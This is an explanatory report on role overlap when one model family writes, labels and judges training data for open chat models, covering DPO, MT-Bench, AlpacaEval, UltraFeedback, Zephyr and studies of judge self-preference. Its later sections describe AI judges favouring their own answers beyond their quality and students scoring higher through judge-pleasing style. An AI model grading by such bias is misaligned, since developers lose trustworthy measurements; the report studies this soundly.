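# When one model family writes, labels and judges open chat training data

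## Background: training a chat model on another model's answers and grading it with a model

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's requests in conversation. During 2023 and 2024, universities, companies and volunteers openly released many such models, and many of these relied on OpenAI's models at three stages. First, an OpenAI model wrote the example answers that the new model learned from. Next, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model for most of that period, compared answers and marked the better ones, and developers used these judgments for a further round of training. Finally, GPT-4 graded the new model, and the developers published the grade as evidence of progress.

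This kind of grade could be circular. It might reflect how useful the new model is to people, or how closely its answers resemble the ones GPT-4 writes and rates highly.

### From a base model to a chat model

Chat training starts from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model contains a good deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions, and may continue a question with more questions.

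Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The procedure does not check whether the examples are true or helpful. People or a stronger model can write them. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford started from 175 instructions and answers written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more, ending up with 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on these examples cost less than another $100. The new model learned the form of the examples as well as their content, and its answers tended to be short because text-davinci-003's were short.

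SFT only gives a model answers to copy. A preference pair adds a comparison: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The older way to use such pairs was to train a separate reward model that predicts the marks, and then to improve the chat model against it by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

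$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before DPO, normally the SFT model. The ratio ρ(y) is the factor by which DPO has changed the probability of an answer y, and 𝔼 is the average over all preference pairs. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to π_ref. For each pair, training increases the difference between how much more probable the chosen answer has become since the start and how much more probable the rejected one has become.

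At the start of training, both ratios are 1, the difference is 0, and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer about 150 times more probable and the rejected one about 150 times less, the difference becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a factor of 150 requires an average change of only about 2.5% per token. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight in each update.

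*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler code and more stable training. DPO's implicit reward matters more for the question of circularity. Rafailov and colleagues point out that β log(π_θ/π_ref) acts as this reward, which DPO fits to the preference marks. They had human marks in mind, but the formula is the same whatever their source. If GPT-4 supplies the marks, DPO fits the new model to GPT-4's preferences, including any that people do not share.

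### One prompt, three roles

In this report, the writer is the model that produces the example answers, and the labeler is the model that marks which of several answers is better. The student is the smaller open model trained on the writer's text or the labeler's preferences. The judge is the model that scores the trained student on a benchmark. Role overlap means that a single model or model family fills two or more of the writer, labeler and judge roles.

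In an invented example, the prompt is "How do I keep my bicycle chain from rusting over the winter?" The writer model answers with a friendly opening line, five numbered steps and a closing reminder to have a worn chain replaced. SFT makes the student model more likely to produce answers like this.

Next, the developers collect two more answers to the prompt from other models. The first is two sentences of advice, to dry the chain after every wet ride and to oil it once a week. The second has much the same advice in six numbered steps under headings, with a warning about using too much oil. The labeler scores the short answer 3 out of 5 and the long one 4.5. The long answer becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair, and DPO trains the student towards it.

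Finally, the developers test the finished student on the question as a benchmark item. The student answers with numbered steps and headings, and the judge gives it 8 out of 10, up from 6 before DPO. A real benchmark should use prompts that are absent from the training data, but a habit of using numbered steps and headings carries over easily to new prompts.

The 8 may be deserved, since a cyclist might well find the longer answer more useful. But if one model wrote the example, labeled it and gave the score, any bias it has toward numbered steps affected all three, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of it reflects that bias rather than real quality.

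One model family filled more than one role from early on. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from OpenAI's ChatGPT, then used GPT-4 to write 80 test questions and grade the model's answers. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Later that year, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used OpenAI models to write the training data, label it and judge the result, and presented the absence of human annotation as an advantage.

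### How MT-Bench and AlpacaEval produce a number

Two benchmarks supplied most of the grades at issue. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the Vicuna Team, introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The benchmark has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly across eight categories including writing, reasoning, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

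GPT-4 reads each answer along with an instruction to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench score is the average of 160 ratings, one for each of two turns on 80 questions, so a student has to gain 16 rating points in total to raise its score by 0.1. GPT-4 often accepted wrong maths answers, so Zheng and colleagues added a reference solution, also generated by GPT-4, to the judge's prompt for maths questions. This cut the failures in a small test from 14 out of 20 to 3.

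AlpacaEval uses comparisons instead of ratings. Its 805 prompts go back to Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, who combined five public test sets. Eighty of the prompts are the Vicuna questions, which means that GPT-4 generated about a tenth of the exam. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, the original version works as follows:

1. The student answers each prompt, and the program pairs its answer with a stored answer from text-davinci-003.
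2. The program shuffles the order of the two, since judges tend to favour particular positions.
3. GPT-4 ranks them.
4. The program averages the results over all prompts, counting two identical answers as half a win.

The outcome is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer to its opponent's. A student that wins 644 of the 805 comparisons has a win rate of 80%. By definition, text-davinci-003 has a win rate of 50% against itself.

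The opponent, text-davinci-003, was also an OpenAI model. Dubois and colleagues had sensibly picked it for AlpacaFarm because it performed about as well as the models they were training, but this meant Alpaca was being compared with the model that had written its training data. In a blind comparison by five of Alpaca's authors, the two were about even, with 90 wins for Alpaca and 89 for text-davinci-003. On AlpacaEval, which used different prompts, longer reference answers and GPT-4 as the judge, Alpaca won only 26.5% of the time.

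A later version replaced both opponent and judge with GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper OpenAI model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, then tested how much length alone could shift the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Their correction, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

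### Why GPT-4 did all three jobs

Developers use models in place of human annotators mostly because models are cheaper and faster. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour for AlpacaFarm. A set of 10,000 preference pairs cost them $3,000, and each evaluation of a model on the 805 prompts cost $242. The AlpacaEval documentation puts 1,000 human comparisons at $300 and about ten hours of work, against $13.60 and 24 minutes for GPT-4. Human evaluation is therefore impractical for a developer who wants to test a dozen versions of a student model in a week.

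Preference training needs far more labels than a benchmark does. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named data as the main obstacle to preference training in open projects, because human annotation is limited by budgets, time and the annotators' knowledge. GPT-4 labeled their dataset, which yields about 340,000 pairs. Having humans compare that many pairs would have cost roughly $100,000 at AlpacaEval's price.

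Training chat models on another model's answers spread even though OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this prohibition as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research.

GPT-4's verdicts had to look sound as well as be cheap, and early evidence suggested that they were close to human judgments. Zheng and colleagues collected around 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. They found that GPT-4 agreed with a person slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. Other groups got similar results.

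| Comparison | GPT-4 with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first turns, ties left out (chance: 50%) | 85% | 81% |
| Zheng and colleagues, first turns, ties included (chance: 33%) | 66% | 63% |
| Cui and colleagues, 400 pairs, ties included (chance: 33%) | 59.7% | 55–58% |
| AlpacaEval, one verdict against the human majority | 69.2% | 65.7% |

These figures, which made GPT-4 a respectable substitute for a crowdworker, are less impressive than they look. In AlpacaEval's data, a rule that always picks the longer answer matches the human majority 62.2% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4's agreement with humans was near 100% for very unequal pairs of models but about 70% for close ones, such as two versions of one student that a developer wants to compare.

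Correcting for chance lowers the figures further. *Rating Roulette* (2025) re-examined MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.478 among people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people, both well below the customary threshold of 0.8. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues report that GPT-4's ratings correlate with human ratings at 0.85 and 0.90 when averaged over whole test sets, but at 0.56 to 0.66 for individual responses.

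Model judges are still widely used, and how well they match people seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that, on human rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but each correlated only weakly with the human consensus.

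None of the 2023 agreement figures shows how reliable a judge is when the same model family also wrote or labeled the training data. The six models in the study by Zheng and colleagues included Alpaca and Vicuna, which had been trained on text from OpenAI models, but none had been trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels. A judge can agree with people often on ordinary answers and less often on answers from a student trained on that judge's preferences.

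Results from 2023 suggest that the worry is practical. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 3,000 selected ChatGPT conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4, and perhaps people, prefer.

The other result comes from AlpacaFarm. When people supplied both the training preferences and the evaluation, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation went on. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both, they never fell. A developer who looked only at GPT-4's verdicts would therefore have missed the point at which further training stopped helping. Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference between the two setups largely to GPT-4 labelling much more consistently than people do, so it is not direct evidence of a shared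 taste. Training on GPT-4's preferences still raised the student's win rate with human judges from 44% to 50%, though training on human preferences raised it to 55%.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard carried a warning that GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. Developers still reported the win rates, often as their main result. If GPT-4 also wrote the answers a model was trained on, it is unclear what a higher win rate shows.

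## Which model wrote, labeled and judged in Zephyr and similar recipes

GPT-4 wrote only a small part of the text that trained Zephyr-7B, but it labeled all of the preference data and graded the finished model. Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face started from the base model Mistral 7B, ran SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback, and reported scores from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The recipe used different models at different stages, and how circular the scores could be depends on which model did each job.

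### UltraChat: GPT-3.5-turbo on both sides of the conversation

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents UltraChat, a dataset of 1,468,352 dialogues meant to cover a very wide range of requests without collecting any from users. Two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the dialogues, with one playing the user and the other answering. The average dialogue has 3.8 turns and almost 1,500 tokens.

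GPT-3.5-turbo also supplied much of the subject matter. Ding and colleagues asked it for 30 broad topics, 30 to 50 subtopics of each, ten questions on every subtopic, and ten more based on each question. In other dialogues, the simulated user asks for a piece of writing in one of 20 formats, or provides a passage of web text and asks the assistant to rewrite, translate or summarise it. The simulated user tended to slip into the assistant's role, so Ding and colleagues instructed it to keep to a given personality.

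Tunstall and colleagues first trained on all of UltraChat. The resulting model got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers then corrected the capitalisation, which was wrong in about 5% of the data, and filtered out the unwanted phrases and less helpful dialogues, leaving about 200,000 dialogues.

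The filters could only catch habits that the developers noticed and disliked. A habit that made answers look good to the developers or to GPT-4 would have stayed in the data.

### UltraFeedback: 17 models write and GPT-4 scores

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public sources. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their ChatGPT conversations, and 10,000 came from UltraChat. Most of the rest came from Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions for chat models, and FLAN, a large collection of language tasks.

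UltraFeedback collected answers to each prompt from four models picked at random from a pool of 17. The pool contained GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's Bard, three Llama 2 chat models from Meta and eleven other open models, which ranged from the fairly strong WizardLM-70B to the weak Pythia-12B. Each model also received a principle about an aspect such as honesty or helpfulness, to vary the answers further. People wrote one principle for each aspect and GPT-4 wrote ten more, so GPT-4 had some influence even on answers it did not write.

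Cui and colleagues saw that if every answer in a certain style were good, a student model could learn to treat the style as a sign of quality. They therefore included strong and weak models from the same series, so that similar styles would appear at different levels of quality. This precaution works less well for OpenAI's style, because the pool had only two OpenAI models and both got very high scores. Alpaca, which was trained on output from an older OpenAI model and scored poorly, is perhaps the closest the pool has to a weak example of that style.

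GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- whether it follows the instruction
- whether it is truthful
- whether it is honest about what the model does not know
- whether it is helpful.

A written standard explained what each score meant. GPT-4 rated all four answers together, to keep its ratings consistent, and had to give a reason for each score. In a separate request, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score for each answer.

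Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. If four answers average 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2, the 4.5 is chosen and each of the others has a one in three chance of being the rejected one. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to learn.

However, Argilla, a data-annotation company that trained a Zephyr variant called Notus, reports that Zephyr's data used the overall scores from the critiques instead of the mean ratings. When Argilla switched to the mean ratings, the chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts.

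Both sets of scores came from GPT-4, so its preferences in this dataset depended heavily on how Cui and colleagues asked for them. Part of the difference was error. Argilla found answers that had a very negative critique but an overall score of 10, the maximum, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Ties probably explain some of the rest, since *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave identical scores to answers of similar quality.

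Merging four aspects into one verdict also means choosing between values. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single chosen-or-rejected label has to favour one of them.

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's preferences with those of human annotators on 400 pairs, only 100 of them from UltraFeedback itself. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators about 60% of the time and with the majority of three annotators 68.6% of the time. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted people's choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

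*When Data is the Algorithm* compared UltraFeedback's labels with those of a separately trained reward model and found that they agreed about 75% of the time. Removing the pairs where they disagreed improved DPO results on almost all benchmarks. Many of UltraFeedback's labels therefore look wrong or arbitrary. Random errors waste training data, but they do not push the student in any particular direction. Circularity requires errors that mostly point the same way and that the judge repeats when grading the student.

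### How many of the chosen answers GPT-4 wrote

GPT-4 was both a member of the pool and the labeler, so it sometimes rated its own text. Its answers came out on top, with GPT-3.5-turbo's just behind. The average ratings in the data of Cui and colleagues include these:

| Model that wrote the answer | GPT-4's average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.48 |
| WizardLM-70B | 4.15 |
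| Bard | 4.12 |
| Vicuna-33B | 3.95 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.60 |

We can't tell from these averages whether GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's models or whether those models gave better answers. In 2023, better answers alone could plausibly have explained the averages.

The averages also don't show how often GPT-4's answer was chosen, but the sampling rule limits the possible range. Each prompt was answered by four of the 17 models, so GPT-4 answered about 24% of the prompts, or some 15,000. It would have written about 24% of the chosen answers if it had won every time, and about 6% if it had won no more often than chance. The true share is probably between the two, because GPT-4 had the highest average rating.

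At least one of the two OpenAI models answered about 43% of the prompts, so other models wrote at least 57% of the chosen answers. In *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), a similar dataset for programming, OpenAI's two models had the highest average scores, but another model wrote the best answer for 73% of the prompts.

OpenAI's indirect influence was wider. Alpaca, Vicuna, UltraLM-13B and UltraLM-65B had all been trained on text by OpenAI models, which for the two UltraLM models was UltraChat. About 86% of the prompts had at least one answer from an OpenAI model or one of these four. That figure only measures how often such text was available, and Alpaca's answers can't have won very often.

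### Three ways for the roles to overlap

Tunstall and colleagues say their main limitation is that they used GPT-4 as a judge, because it is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it" and towards long answers that may be wrong. Whether and how such a bias can affect the score depends on which two of the three roles (writer, labeler and judge) the same model family fills.

SFT passes the writer's style to the student, as the answers about car cleaning showed. If the judge prefers that style for reasons unrelated to quality, the student scores higher without being more useful. This can happen without preference labels. In Zephyr's case, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the SFT answers and GPT-4 judged, so the effect would require GPT-4 to favour a related model's style as well as its own.

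DPO trains the student towards the text the labeler prefers, regardless of which model wrote it. In one UltraFeedback prompt, the user greets the model and asks whether it would mind discussing transport logistics for an experiment. Bard replied that it was doing well and was always happy to talk about the subject, and GPT-4 rated this reply 2 out of 5. Llama-2-70b-chat promised "safe, ethical, and respectful" responses and added that it had no personal opinions, and GPT-4 rated this reply 5.

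OpenAI's models wrote neither answer, but a student model trained on the pair would still move closer to GPT-4's preferences. It would also learn a disclaimer much like the one that Tunstall and colleagues filtered out of UltraChat. But GPT-4 did not always prefer such disclaimers. When a prompt asked for a personal account of being on stage, GPT-4 gave a 3 to an answer that began by explaining that an AI has no such experience, and a 5 to one that simply told the story.

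**Writer and labeler.** The models that answer the prompts in a preference dataset are writers too, since DPO makes the chosen answers more probable. If the labeler is one of them and rates its own text higher, more of that text ends up among the chosen answers. Intel's Orca pairs are an extreme case, because the answer from an OpenAI model was labeled as chosen on authorship alone. This overlap distorts the training data, but it can't inflate the student's score unless the judge also rates that text higher. With an unrelated judge, the student might turn out worse.

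Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) call the same roles teacher, critic and evaluator in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They deliberately used one model as both critic and evaluator, with the same prompt, so that the training objective would match the test as closely as possible. They ran the experiments with Anthropic's Claude as well as GPT-4, so role overlap is not specific to OpenAI.

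They also point out that popular SFT datasets contained a lot of text from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from GPT-4, a stronger model. Zephyr fits this description. An improvement after DPO could therefore come from better supervision, from GPT-4's preferences, or from both.

### Who did what in six recipes

Lambert (2024) wrote in *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s* that most fine-tuning data at the time derived from GPT-4 or a related model. Lambert, who had worked on both Zephyr and Tulu 2, traced their preference data to versions of UltraFeedback.

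Ivison, Wang and colleagues developed Tulu 2 mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and described it in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). Its training data came from more varied writers than Zephyr's. Tulu 2's predecessor, described in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), was trained on a mixture of human-written and GPT-written examples. Tulu 2 used a smaller, revised mixture that, according to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, gave more weight to worked reasoning examples from FLAN.

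The UltraChat and UltraFeedback teams also trained models on their own data. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on UltraChat to make UltraLLaMA. ChatGPT, which had written the training data, also judged the model on more than 300 questions written by GPT-4. It rated UltraLLaMA 9.02 out of 10, slightly above Vicuna's 8.96.

Cui and colleagues used a reward model to improve UltraLM-13B, a student trained on UltraChat. They trained the reward model on 749,702 pairs, 340,025 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from datasets of human preferences. During reinforcement learning, UltraLM-13B wrote new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. They named the resulting model UltraLM-13B-PPO, after the training algorithm.

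Zhu, Frick and colleagues present Starling-7B in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. They started from OpenChat 3.5, an existing chat model, and trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings in a dataset called Nectar. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, or 3.8 million possible pairs. GPT-4 wrote some of the answers, so it ranked its own text against other models' text.

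| Recipe | Writer | Labeler | Judge | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraLLaMA | ChatGPT | None | ChatGPT | Writer and judge: same model |
| Zephyr-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo for SFT; pool of 17 models for preference answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Labeler and judge: same model. Writer and judge: mostly same family. Writer and labeler: at most 24% of chosen answers |
| Notus-7B | As for Zephyr | GPT-4, using mean ratings | GPT-4 | As for Zephyr |
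| Tulu 2 with DPO | People and OpenAI models for SFT; UltraFeedback's pool for preference answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | As for Zephyr, but people wrote part of the SFT data |
| UltraLM-13B-PPO | ChatGPT for SFT; later the student itself | GPT-4 for 45% of pairs, people for 55% | GPT-4 | Labeler and judge: partial. Writer and judge: same family. Writer and labeler: only in the reward model's data |
| Starling-7B | OpenChat 3.5's sources for SFT; several models, including GPT-4, for the ranked answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Labeler and judge: same model. Writer and labeler: some ranked answers. Writer and judge: through those answers |

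In every recipe with preference training, GPT-4 was the judge and had also supplied all or nearly half of the labels. The overlap between writer and judge varies more: it is complete for UltraLLaMA, mostly between related models for Zephyr and Notus, and weaker for Tulu 2. UltraLM-13B-PPO and Starling-7B learn GPT-4's preferences through a reward model, so they are not trained directly on GPT-4's own answers at that stage.

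### Two imaginary judges

Role overlap makes circularity possible, but how much harm it does depends on the judge. Suppose one model writes the example answers, labels the preference pairs and judges the student, and that it always ranks answers by their true quality, meaning how useful they are to the person who asked. Every chosen answer is then better than the rejected one, so DPO moves the student towards better answers, and the score on new prompts accurately measures how good the student has become.

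Arithmetic with a reliable calculator comes close to this. A developer can use the calculator to select correct training answers and again to mark the student's answers to new problems, without needing a different calculator just for independence.

Now imagine a judge that recognises quality perfectly but has one irrelevant taste: it adds a point whenever an answer ends with "I hope this helps!" Its average score S is

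$$S = q + b\,t$$

where q is the average quality of the answers, b is the bonus (here 1 point) and t is the share of answers that end with the phrase. Training changes the score by

$$\Delta S = \Delta q + b\,\Delta t.$$

Only Δq is a real improvement. Suppose the student's quality is 6 both before and after training, and it starts out using the phrase in 10% of its answers. The table shows what happens to the score, depending on which model has the taste or the habit.

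| Who has the taste or habit | Answers with the phrase after training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and judge | 90% | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Writer and judge | 80% | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Writer and labeler | 90% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Judge only | 10% | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The percentages after training are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The score rises without any gain in quality when the judge shares its preference with a model that shaped the training data. If only the judge has the preference, the student's score is slightly too high both before and after training, so the comparison remains fair. If the writer and labeler have it but the judge does not, the student learns a pointless phrase that does not raise its score.

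In practice, training usually changes quality too. If the student in the first row also improved by half a point, its score would rise by 1.3, and you couldn't tell from the score that more than half of the rise came from a closing phrase.

If the labeler and the judge were unrelated models that both favored the phrase, the score would be just as inflated as if they were the same model. Overlap between the two matters because it makes a shared preference very likely, and a judge from another company helps only if it lacks that preference.

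GPT-4 lies somewhere between these imaginary judges. One way to find out where is to keep the student fixed and change the judge, as Cui and colleagues did on a small scale with UltraLM-13B-PPO. Averaged over three test sets, the student won 67.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, 76.1% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and 64.3% by majority vote of three people.

If the student had mainly learned a taste peculiar to GPT-4, GPT-4's figure should have been the highest, and it wasn't. But the numbers would also fit a taste that GPT-4 and Claude share and people don't. GPT-4 and people disagreed more on individual prompt sets than the averages show. On prompts from UltraChat, GPT-4 gave the student 61.0% of the comparisons and people gave it 46.3%. On prompts from Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 gave it 57.1% and people gave it 68.1%. Each of these figures is based on at most 100 pairs. The experiment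 is also weaker evidence about Zephyr, because more than half of the reward model's training pairs came from people, while Zephyr's preference labels all came from GPT-4.

### Leaked test prompts are a separate problem

A score can also mislead when the student saw the test questions during training. UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Tunstall and colleagues reported Zephyr's TruthfulQA result alongside its chat scores. Argilla credits researchers at the Allen Institute for AI with spotting the overlap, and warns that the TruthfulQA results of Zephyr and Notus are probably inaccurate.

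This version of TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, so a judge model's preferences can't affect the scoring. The score may still be too high because the student model was trained on the test questions. Circularity, by contrast, can inflate scores even on new questions, because the student carries its habits over to them.

The remedies also differ. Cui and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for runs of 13 words that also occur in the test sets of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and removed the 48 examples that contained them. They advised other developers to repeat the search for their own benchmarks. Removing these examples protects AlpacaEval against leaked prompts, but the remaining labels still reflect GPT-4's preferences. Changing the judge would not fix the leak of TruthfulQA questions.

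## Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference means a judge favours its own answers more than their quality warrants. The qualification matters because a strong model often writes the better answer. If GPT-4 compares its answers with a weak model's and picks its own 90 times out of 100, it may have been right all 90 times.

### Earned and unearned credit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate a correct preference from a biased one with a short formula. A judge and an opponent answer the same prompts, and the judge then says which answer in each pair is better. An outside standard, such as an answer key or a panel of other models, settles which answer really is better. Three quantities describe the result:

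- Acc is the share of prompts on which the judge's own answer is the better one.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.

The judge's average vote for its own answers is Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. A flawless judge would vote for its own answers exactly as often as they are better, which is Acc. The bias is the difference between the two:

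$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} \;-\; \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

The first term is unearned credit, the votes the judge gives to its own worse answers. The second is unrecognised merit, the votes its better answers should have received but didn't.

Suppose Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. Over 100 prompts, the judge's answer is better on 60, and the judge votes for it on 54 of those. On the other 40, where its answer is worse, the judge still votes for it 16 times. In total, the judge votes for its own answer 70 times, though that answer is better only 60 times, and the formula gives 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10.

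A positive bias does not prove favouritism, though. A judge that picks answers at random has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. If the judge is a weak model whose own answers are better only 20% of the time, its bias is 0.30, even though its choices are random. A strong model that also judged at random, but whose answers were better 80% of the time, would have a bias of −0.30. A convincing test of self-preference therefore needs a sound standard of quality and a way to tell favouritism from poor judgment.

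### Human votes and news summaries

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave to six models with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models.

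Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether models favoured their own answers, because they had too little data and the differences were too small. They added that a controlled test is hard to run, because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

News summaries allow a closer comparison because every answer has the same task and a similar length. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary of an article with the other two models' summaries and a human's, without being told who had written each one. In a separate test, each model had to say which of two summaries was its own. In the table, 0.5 means that a model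 showed no preference in the first test or could not recognise its own text in the second.

| Judge | Preference for own summaries, XSUM | Preference for own summaries, CNN/DailyMail | Recognition of own summaries, XSUM | Recognition of own summaries, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 0.672 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.535 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.505 |

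To test whether GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was deserved, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators, who preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63%. GPT-4's own preference was considerably stronger. However, its scores in the table also cover comparisons with human-written summaries, which the annotators did not compare and which all three judges rated lowest relative to their own.

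When two models judge the same pairs of their summaries, their preferences for their own work add up to more than 1, a result that doesn't depend on the annotators. So on some articles each model must prefer its own summary, and they can't both be right. Guessing would not produce this, because the preferences of two guessing judges add up to exactly 1.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They trained GPT-3.5 on 500 XSUM articles to pick out its own summaries. On other XSUM articles, its recognition score rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.582 to 0.898. Across many training runs, preference increased roughly linearly with recognition.

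As a control, the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models' recognition and preference scores fell on the same line, which the researchers took as a sign that side effects of training did not explain the link. But training may have taught the models a habit that carried over from one question to another, which would move both scores together without either causing the other. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, it scored 0.169 on recognition and 0.188 on preference, perhaps because it kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was, and its own summaries were short.

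Swapping labels tests the idea more directly. When each XSUM summary carried its true author's name, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73. When the researchers swapped the names, it fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 mostly preferred the other author's summary when it was labelled as GPT-4's. On CNN/DailyMail, the same swap lowered the preference only from 0.94 to 0.89, so something other than the label must explain most of it. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval show no author names, so a judge would have to recognise its own text without a label. GPT-4 can do this to some extent when it sees two summaries side by side. When it saw one at a time, it nearly always denied having written it, even when it had.

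### Familiar text and perplexity

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used pairs of chat answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For each of eight judges, they took the pairs that included the judge's own answer and measured how often the judge agreed with the user's vote.

GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clear gaps, while most of the others were close to zero and three were negative.

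The counts behind the figure of 0.520 are less alarming than the figure itself. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (87.6%) and the other answer in 278. GPT-4 voted for its own answer in 2,012 pairs (89.9%), so its bias by the formula of Roytburg and colleagues is only 2.3 percentage points. GPT-4 often voted for its own answer when users preferred the other one, but there were few such pairs, and it also sometimes voted against its own answer when users preferred it.

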